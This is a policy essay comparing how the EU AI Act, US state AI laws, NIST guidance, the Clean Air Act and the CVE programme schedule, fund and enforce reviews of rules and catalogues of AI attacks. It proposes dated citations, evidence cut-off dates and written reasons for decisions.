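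The first yearly assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary. Officials consulted member states, ran a public consultation that drew 547 responses, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. They set aside almost half as outside the Act's scope or covered by other EU laws, and took a closer look at about 30%. The newest incidents were from 31 May 2025, so the production lag was 354 days, almost twice that of MITRE's 2025 list of software weaknesses.

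Two features of the method make the existing lists look more satisfactory than the evidence justifies. First, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed extra prohibitions and about 20% proposed changes to Annex III, but the Commission assumed that everyone who skipped these questions was satisfied with the lists. Second, the OECD's database relies mostly on press coverage, so it will miss attacks that victims kept quiet. OWASP's incident records probably miss them too.

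Most of the member states that responded thought it too early to change anything. Authorities could not yet enforce the prohibitions, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. One government asked whether the EU should prohibit AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing laws on cyberattacks seemed sufficient and added the question to its monitoring list. This was probably the right decision, because a badly worded ban could also prohibit the tools that red teams use.

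If the Commission finds a gap in Article 5, it can't amend the article itself, so it reports the gap and considers proposing a new law. If the gap is in Annex III, it can add a use by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The new use has to fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed.

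### The prohibition that came before the report

The first assessment identified one potential gap in Article 5, which did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had considered whether the existing bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities applied, but these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

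Legislators had almost finished closing the gap by the time the Commission published this finding. Spain had proposed a new prohibition, and the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects other governments' comments on it from late February. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the wider package of amendments to the Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council's representative undertook on 13 May to approve the agreed text, a week before the date of the Commission's report. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June. The amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, contains two new prohibitions on such systems, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

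The published review therefore can't have caused the amendment, although officials may have shared their analysis earlier. Legislators were already negotiating a bill, and adding to it was faster than waiting for a report and then starting a new bill. The yearly assessment may be more useful for problems that attract less attention. The Commission is also monitoring AI companions, AI-assisted scams and debt collection software. Its next report, based on an assessment due in 2026, could show whether the evidence on them has become stronger.

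The amendment left Article 112 unchanged but postponed the rules on high-risk systems, and those for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027. There will therefore be no practical experience of those rules for the 2026 and 2027 assessments, and at most eight months of it for the 2028 report on new areas. Legislators who postpone a rule should probably check whether the review dates still make sense.

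### The attacks named in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but not prompt injection. The Commission doesn't have to check this article every year, and the 2026 amendment did not change it.

The Act's general wording makes this less serious than it sounds. Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, and a hidden instruction in an email arguably fits that description. Its list of attacks also isn't exhaustive, so a company can't safely ignore an attack just because the Act doesn't name it. A more detailed list would have been more useful in 2024 but would have become outdated sooner.

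When Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027, its list of attacks will be almost three and a half years old. The first required review of the whole Act is due in August 2029. But the Commission's 2028 report must pay attention to the Act's supporting technical standards, where most of the detail on attacks belongs.

The amendment also added Annex XIV, which looks much more like a taxonomy. It gives codes to types of AI system, and the bodies that certify high-risk systems use the codes to state which types they can assess. Agents come under AIH 0401, which covers "other emerging AI technologies". The Commission can add, withdraw or move codes by delegated act as technology changes, but Article 112 does not set a date for checking them. Agents are already in wide use, so their place in a catch-all category will probably need revision soon.

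### The EU's code of practice

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how developers of models like those behind chatbots can meet their obligations under the Act. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate, so signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that its AI Office will review the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice at least every two years. If that period runs from publication in July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027. The office "may facilitate formal updates" in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, so a review may not lead to an update.

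The two-year interval is a commitment on a web page, which the Commission can change far more easily than a law. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had an appendix to its safety section with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the code, but the final safety chapter has no such appendix. The Act requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor "regularly" whether codes of practice achieve their objectives, but sets no interval.

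The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about companies' own frameworks. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must assess their frameworks every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Possible reasons include a serious incident or near miss, a change in how the company develops models, and safeguards that have become less effective.

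In each assessment, the company checks whether its framework suits the risks, including those it expects from its models over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the framework since the last assessment. Any update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days.

The incident trigger also covers "similar models", so an attack on one company's model can require its competitors to reassess their frameworks. This could spread the lessons of an attack faster than a yearly review, but only if the competitors hear about it, and the victim's report to the AI Office does not automatically become public.

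Samwald and colleagues also list four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. A review of the code would cover this list, but even before a review, signatories must consider other risks, including any that the AI Office tells them about.

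The four risks concern harm that a model might do or help people do, whereas NIST and MITRE catalogue attacks on the model itself. A separate security appendix covers some of these attacks, mainly theft of a model's parameters but also tampering with training data. It sets a shorter interval for one task, requiring developers to check at least every six months which people and software can access an unreleased model's parameters. Permissions change whenever somebody joins or leaves a project, so a yearly check would be too slow.

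### California's two yearly reviews

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has yearly revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

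*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, says a large developer "shall review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The framework must also describe the criteria that trigger an update, so each company publishes its own rule for when to act sooner. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

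The law largely leaves the content of the framework to the company. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could review its framework on time, notice that it doesn't mention a new attack on agents, and decide that no update is appropriate. Publication offers some protection, because outsiders can compare one company's framework with another's.

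A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill. The penalty makes a framework's commitments more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to weaken them. At the yearly review, a cautious lawyer may well suggest replacing "we will test every model for prompt injection" with "we test for relevant attacks". Developers must justify material changes, which makes it a little harder to weaken a commitment unnoticed.

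The other review concerns the scope of the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. A definition based on computing power needs this check because training could become more efficient. If training took a tenth of the computing power, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous.

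The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and any change needs a new law, so a company could remain outside SB 53 for a year or more after the department recommends including it. Still, the recommendations give legislators a public record to act on. Without it, they would have to notice the problem themselves.

SB 53 also requires the state to publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents. The report may be more useful to editors of threat catalogues than either review, provided it describes how the incidents happened as well as counting them.

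### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as the trade site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for incident reports. As in California, developers must review their frameworks every year and decide for themselves whether an update is appropriate. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports, which could reveal weaknesses shared by several frameworks.

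Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

How well the audits keep up with threats will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could approve a framework that doesn't cover agents. To judge whether the framework is adequate as well, the auditor needs something to compare it with, and a current catalogue of attacks would be an obvious choice. The law could then make catalogues more important without mentioning them, and auditors using an old edition would be judging frameworks against an out-of-date list of attacks.

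### NIST's framework and its 2028 review

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI. NIST commits in the text to reviewing the framework regularly and expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. That is about five years after publication, the same limit ISO sets for reviewing its standards.

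The review determines whether an update is appropriate, so it need not produce a new version. NIST planned to change the first part of the version number for a major revision, and to go from 1.0 to 1.1 for a minor one. A table in the document would record each change with its date. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, and said it would consider comments on the Playbook twice a year.

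NIST may change the framework for political reasons before any scheduled review. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The recommendation was not a response to new attacks or better evidence about old ones. A review date sets a deadline for reexamining a text, but it doesn't prevent earlier changes for other reasons.

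The framework briefly mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns, but not prompt injection. Even if a complete review in 2028 added a sentence on attacks against agents, readers would still need NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS for the details.

### Citing a dated edition

Legislators can require companies to follow a published list of attacks rather than write a new one, but then they have to decide what happens when the publisher revises it.

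A US federal agency can make an outside document part of a regulation through "incorporation by reference", which gives the document legal force without reprinting it. The agency needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register and has to identify the document by details such as its title, date and edition. Later revisions are not included, so the agency has to amend its regulation to adopt one.

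A fixed edition lets a company find out exactly what the law requires and lets its auditor check against the same text. If a regulation cited the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, NISTAML.015 would keep its legal meaning even if NIST later merged or renumbered the entry. The public would also have a chance to comment before a new edition became binding.

The drawback of citing a specific edition of a standard is that the citation goes out of date. In March 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration updated its rules on protective eyewear to accept the 2010 edition of the American standard, although a 2015 edition had already come out. Older safety goggles probably still protect workers well enough, but a six-year-old list of attacks on AI would be much less useful.

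### Citing the latest version

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves. A company accused of a violation has a defence if it discovered the problem through an internal review and substantially complies with either the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the Risk Management Framework, or another recognised risk management framework.

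Texas legislators never have to update the law's reference to NIST's guidance, but NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. The White House can also change it indirectly, by telling NIST what to revise. Courts in some US states have objected to laws that automatically adopt future versions of outside documents, because legislators may not be allowed to hand over their lawmaking power.

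The Texas version is one of the milder forms. It offers a defence rather than creating a duty, requires only substantial compliance, and lets companies choose a different framework. If a law instead fined every company that failed to follow the latest version of a catalogue, the publisher could create new offences by adding entries, and MITRE adds entries roughly once a month.

Certified companies had three years to move to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, but the Texas law gives no transition period for a new NIST profile. A company that followed the old version closely could have a weaker defence the day after NIST replaced it. However, the law requires only substantial compliance, so a court could find that a company still adopting the new version meets the requirement.

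The latest version of a document may be hard to identify. NIST has moved its taxonomy to a new series and has begun replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its titles. If it did the same to the Generative AI Profile, a court might have to decide whether the new document was a version of the old one. Publishers could avoid this dispute by stating in each new edition which document it replaces.

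### References that name no document

Some rules refer to good practice in general. Samwald and colleagues repeatedly ask for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. This wording never needs a new edition, and no single publisher controls it, but compliance is hard to audit. A company and a regulator can easily disagree about whether a three-month-old prompt injection test is still state of the art, and they have no reference document that gives the answer.

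A law would probably work better if it cited a dated edition of an attack catalogue and let an agency adopt later editions through a short procedure. The EU's arrangement for Annex III is a possible model, since the Commission can change the list without a new law but Parliament and the Council have three months to object. The agency could also set a date for each change to take effect. For example, companies might have to test for every attack in NIST's 2025 index from the start, and for attacks added in a later edition starting six months after the agency adopts it. NIST could then revise its list whenever the evidence justified it, and companies would still know what to test for and by when.

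## Who carries out reviews, and what happens when they are late

A law that cites an attack catalogue depends on somebody continuing to revise the catalogue. Publishers need money, staff and fresh evidence to do this, and a few also answer to outsiders who can insist on a review. The five designs below differ most in whether outsiders have that power.

| Design and example | Who decides | Who pays | Who supplies evidence | Who can force a review |
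|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency: NIST's taxonomy | NIST and its co-authors | Congress | Researchers, companies, public comments | Congress or the White House |
| Federally funded non-profit: MITRE's list of software flaws | MITRE, with an advisory board | A US government agency | Software makers and researchers | The agency, through its contract |
| Volunteer community: OWASP's lists | Project leaders, after a vote | Sponsors, and volunteers who give their time | Practitioners and incident databases | Nobody |
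| Standards committee: ISO/IEC 27001 | National members, by vote | Members and buyers of the standards | Experts on the committee | ISO's rules, which require a vote within five years |
| Statutory advisory panel: US air quality standards | The head of a government agency, after hearing the panel | Congress | Agency scientists and the panel | Private parties, by going to court |

When NIST missed its annual review of the taxonomy in March 2026, readers could only complain. The same is true for people who rely on OWASP, whose work depends on volunteers and sponsors. Review clauses in AI law place a firmer duty on some bodies, but they are too new to show how well such a duty is met over decades. Air quality reviews offer a longer record, going back to 1980.

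### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for US programmes that routinely update old rules to reflect new knowledge, a practice they called "planned adaptation". To qualify, a programme needed an advance commitment to re-examine the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-examination.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 reported initiatives, most of them in environmental, health and safety regulation. They first dropped more than half, either because they could not confirm them or because the initiatives had changed only minor matters such as reporting requirements. Six of the dropped cases were promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years. They could not confirm that any agency had kept such a promise.

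Next they kept only the five programmes that both gathered evidence and changed rules. They dropped the federal highway safety agency, which had published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, because its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

| Programme | What starts a review | Who assesses the evidence | Record by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | A five-year deadline | Agency scientists and an outside panel | Often late, but several standards changed |
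| Civil aviation safety | An accident | The National Transportation Safety Board | Authorities had adopted over 80% of the board's recommendations |
| Drug safety | Reports of side effects | The Food and Drug Administration | Weak, because doctors had little incentive to report |
| Human nutrition | Roughly every five years, later whenever sponsors paid | Panels at the National Academies | No core funding since 1995 |
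| Animal nutrition | A group of funders coming together | Panels at the National Academies | Declining support from the main sponsors |

The count of five may be too high. McCray and colleagues describe the nutrition reviews as "firmly scheduled", but they also report that these became occasional once regular funding stopped. The stronger version of drug review, with a full reassessment five years after a drug reaches the market, was a 2006 proposal from the Institute of Medicine. That leaves air quality as the only one of the five with a working review schedule. The count could also be too low, because the search was informal and may have missed programmes that worked well but drew little attention.

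Among the five programmes, in the cases whose origins McCray and colleagues traced, outsiders, usually Congress, imposed the arrangement on the agency. Agencies had understandable reasons to be reluctant. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversing a decision looks weak, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones.

The programmes also kept the people who assess the evidence apart from the people who change the rule. Congress made the aviation safety board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the aviation regulator, among others, of resisting the board's advice. AI catalogues mostly lack this separation. The same people judge the research and write NIST's taxonomy, so they review their own earlier choices. This matters less for a voluntary list than for a binding rule.

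McCray and colleagues also argue that scheduled reviews create a demand for research. If everyone regards a decision as permanent, funders have little reason to pay for studies that might overturn it. Before the planned reviews of the standard for airborne particles, Congress funded a ten-year research effort on the main gaps in knowledge. A known review date for guidance on AI attacks could similarly give researchers a reason to retest old defences, as long as they believed the review would happen on schedule.

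The idea has continued to attract some interest. In January 2016, two of the three authors helped to organise an international conference on it that covered self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

### The five-year duty in the Clean Air Act

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* required the agency's head, the Administrator, to "complete a thorough review" of the limits and the science behind them by the end of 1980, and requires another every five years. The Administrator must then make any revisions that are appropriate, but may find that none are.

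A committee of seven outside experts reviews the same material. It must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. Besides recommending changes, the committee has to identify gaps in the science and describe the research that would fill them.

The committee's deadline falls about a year before the Administrator's. The Administrator can reject the committee's advice but must explain any important difference from it, as the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) sets out. On paper this is a very good design, with a deadline, independent evidence, a named decision-maker and a duty to give reasons.

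EPA was late from the start. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had reviewed only one of the six standards by the 1980 deadline. EPA took four more years to finish two others and expected to complete the remaining three in 1989. GAO blamed long internal and external reviews, turnover among the agency's leaders, and managers who waited for new studies or for someone to re-examine old ones. EPA estimated that it had spent about $348 million on the standards since the 1978 fiscal year, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain the delay.

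Reviews continued to run late under both parties. Pruitt (2018), then the EPA Administrator, wrote in a memo that the agency was "routinely taking twice that time" to finish a review. He ordered it to complete the next reviews of ozone and particles by late 2020, and it did. E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA* reported that critics questioned whether he was motivated as much by the end of the presidential term as by the law.

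The reviews were useful even though they were late. Early policy targeted visible black smoke. Studies later showed that smaller particles were more strongly linked to illness, and EPA moved the standard first to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that EPA would have made these changes as readily without the required reviews. They also suggest that an interval longer than five years might be adequate, because the science and the policy work move slowly.

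Some members of Congress also want a longer interval, for different reasons. BillTrack50's *Clean Air and Economic Advancement Reform Act* (2025) page describes a bill that would extend it to ten years. A House committee approved the bill 27 to 23 in January 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*, which quotes the sponsor's complaint that strict standards hold back economic growth. In practice, EPA has completed reviews roughly every ten years. But if the agency is late because it waits for new studies and keeps changing leaders, a longer interval won't solve either problem, and EPA might start to miss the new deadline too.

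### What the lawsuits achieved

Private parties can sue EPA when it misses a deadline, and environmental groups have often done so. In the best-documented case, from 1994, EPA had not reviewed the science on particle pollution for almost 12 years or the standard for almost seven, and it proposed to finish the review in December 1998. According to ELR's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994), a summary of the order, the court held that EPA had gone beyond missing a deadline and had "nullified" the review process that Congress designed. The court ordered EPA to finish by 31 January 1997, 22 months earlier than the agency had proposed.

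The court saved those months by leaving out a review by the White House budget office and cutting the public comment period to the legal minimum of 60 days. It also removed the scientific committee's checks of interim drafts, although the committee still reviewed the main documents. The committee's chairs later complained about this kind of pressure. Pruitt quotes one who wrote in 2006 that EPA was always having to "hurry things along" to meet a court's deadline or a settlement.

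Lawsuits remained part of the process long afterwards. The 2013 revision of the particle standard was partly a response to a court order and a consent agreement, according to *Air Quality*, a report for Congress (Esworthy, 2015). In 2022 the Center for Biological Diversity and other groups sued over missed reviews of the standards that protect the environment, rather than human health, from nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and particles (Center for Biological Diversity, 2022).

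Critics say these suits distort EPA's priorities. Yeatman (2014) argues that the agency has far more duties with deadlines than it has resources to meet, and that letting people sue over any of them gives plaintiffs influence over which work it does first. This is a reasonable objection to setting hundreds of deadlines, but it is much less persuasive against a single review every five years, especially one that protects people from a pollutant as harmful as fine particles.

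A bigger weakness of the right to sue is that it helps only when somebody who can afford a lawyer also trusts the reviewer. By April 2026, EPA was overdue on its reviews of ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide, according to *NAAQS* (2026), an update from the law firm Jenner & Block. The last completed review of carbon monoxide dates from 2011, so the next was due in 2016. Yet nobody had a suit pending to force any of these five reviews, because environmental groups expected to dislike the result.

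### Early revisions and dismissed advisers

The 2026 court case concerned a revision that came early. In December 2020, with its scientific committee split, EPA kept the yearly limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. A new Administrator reopened the question in June 2021, and EPA added recent studies to the evidence without redoing the whole assessment. The committee, which had new members, all agreed that the limit should be lower. EPA lowered it to 9 in March 2024.

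Industry groups argued that EPA could not revise a standard early without a thorough review. After the next change of president, EPA adopted this view and asked the court to cancel the agency's rule. The D.C. Circuit refused in June 2026. It described the five-year duty as "an action-forcing device" that sets a minimum and does not stop the agency from acting sooner. The court reasoned that requiring a thorough review for every early change would prevent a prompt response to new science. The early revision does not excuse EPA from the next thorough review. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

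The ruling supports combining a fixed calendar with out-of-cycle updates, at least as a reading of this statute. But even a "prompt" revision can take a long time. This one took 33 months from the announcement to the final rule, longer than the interval between any two versions of NIST's taxonomy.

EPA has dismissed its clean air advisers twice, but the review deadline remains. In 2021 it dismissed the whole committee and later reappointed two of its members, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed everyone again, as The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards* reported. It named replacements in March 2026, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives 22 July as the date of their first meeting. EPA therefore went almost 18 months without a sitting committee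 to do work that the law requires.

Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, writes that industry representatives largely replaced the members of the panels that still exist. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists two people from manufacturers, two from state regulators, an eye doctor and two others from private firms, so whether "largely" is accurate depends on whether the private firms count as industry. Some of the dismissed advisers are regrouping under two non-profits, but the Administrator has no duty to explain himself if he ignores their advice, however good it is.

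### The vulnerability database backlog

Some security reviewers have also fallen behind, mainly because they lacked capacity. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives every publicly reported software flaw an identifier. NIST then adds details to its National Vulnerability Database, such as a severity score and the products affected, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. NIST calls this step "enrichment".

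A backlog of entries without these details has built up since early 2024. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year before. NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 but still could not keep up, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses and flaws in critical software. It aims to process the first group within one business day, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Other flaws are still listed, but labelled "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports that NIST also stopped routinely analysing older entries it had not yet analysed.

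NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that registered the flaw has already supplied one. This saves work but removes a second opinion on scores that often come from the maker of the faulty product. Users who need an analysis of a "Not Scheduled" flaw can ask for one by email, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Part of the backlog therefore disappeared because NIST redefined it. The new arrangement is still better for readers than an open-ended queue, because they can see which entries nobody plans to examine. An AI catalogue that receives more submissions than its editors can review could do the same. For instance, MITRE might promise a quick decision on attacks that criminals have already used and publish the rest labelled as unreviewed.

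### The CVE funding scare

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the existing list would stay online but that it would add no new vulnerabilities after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). MITRE predicted in its warning letter that this would harm national databases, security tools and the teams that respond to attacks.

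CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the programme, extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. It used an existing 11-month option, which ran to March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA later denied that money had been the problem and called it a "contract administration issue", but MITRE said CISA had found "incremental funding". Either problem would have stopped new entries, so the difference hardly matters to someone who relies on the list.

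By early 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. In *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, Brumfield cites sources who say the programme appears to have moved from discretionary money to a protected line in CISA's budget. A copy of the article on longform.social adds that the programme's board heard in January there would be "no funding cliff in March". According to a summary on daily.dev, even board members have not seen the full terms, so the arrangement is hard to check from outside.

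The scare also produced alternatives. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) reported that some board members had announced a new non-profit that was ready to take over. The European Union also launched its own vulnerability database. A second list is a useful backup, but users will need yet another crosswalk if both lists assign their own identifiers.

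If ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy lost their funding, the published copies would probably stay online and look complete. Readers could tell only from the dates that nobody was adding to them.

### What one commenter asked NIST for

CAISI's January 2026 request for information on agent security gave outsiders a chance to ask for a review cycle. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, responded with *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which makes several requests about revision, but none includes a fixed interval. This is one of more than 500 responses, so it can't show what other respondents wanted.

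FDD asked NIST to update three of its general security documents to cover agents, along with the assessment procedures for one of them. It wanted NIST to prioritize the control overlays for agents and publish interim advice for federal agencies that can't wait. It recommended testing before an agency first approves an agent and again after significant changes to the model or its settings. FDD also wanted a national testing centre whose results would feed into ATLAS and standards.

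The request for interim advice looks well judged in hindsight, because NIST had still not published a draft overlay for agents by 2 December 2026. The request to extend ATLAS beyond its "classical machine-learning origins" was partly out of date, because MITRE had added its main set of agent techniques the previous September. But FDD named some gaps that those techniques may not cover, such as attacks that spread from one agent to another.

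Retesting an individual agent after each major change makes sense, but it does less to keep the guidance current, because the guidance can go out of date even when the agent stays the same. By McCray and colleagues' criteria, FDD's proposals would supply the evidence but not the commitment to re-examine the guidance. The highway safety agency also had evidence without that commitment, and its studies did not lead to new rules.

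### Funding, cut-offs, reasons and remedies

The evidence from these cases is clearest for regular funding. The nutrition reviews came about every five years while the National Institutes of Health paid for them, and became irregular when organisers had to find new sponsors each time. A protected budget isn't enough if the workload grows faster than the budget, as it did at the vulnerability database, or if managers keep putting off decisions, as they did at EPA. There is also the question of who controls the money. A publisher with several funders is harder to shut down suddenly, but it has to satisfy more organisations.

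GAO found that some reviews were late because managers were waiting for the next study. A published cut-off date for evidence would address this problem, since new studies are always coming, especially in AI. Editors can close a draft more easily when everyone knows that late findings will go into the next edition, and readers can see how old the evidence is. The cut-off has to come with a way to make urgent changes, or it becomes an excuse to ignore an attack that appears just after it.

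Publishers should also have to explain a decision to change nothing. When EPA kept its particle limit in 2020, the Administrator gave his reasons, including that the average particle level across the main studies was 13.5 micrograms, above the limit of 12. Readers could disagree with him, and the next reviewers knew which evidence to re-examine. For a catalogue of attacks, one page would be enough to give the date of the review, what the editors looked at, and why the old entries still hold. Explaining the decision also removes some of the pressure to make pointless changes to look busy.

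A remedy for delay is the hardest of the four to design. Lawsuits got EPA to finish reviews but led to rushed advice. They also depend on plaintiffs who want the outcome, and would be excessive for voluntary guidance. A standby publisher, like the non-profit that the CVE board members announced, protects against a complete stop but does little about ordinary delays.

A milder tool from US administrative law might suit guidance better. Since 1946, people affected by a federal rule have been able to ask the agency to amend it, and the agency must give a reason if it refuses. NIST could voluntarily do the same for its taxonomy, for example by replying in writing within 60 days to anyone who shows that an entry is wrong or missing. Under that policy, it would have had to explain why it left a known error in the index of its 2025 edition.
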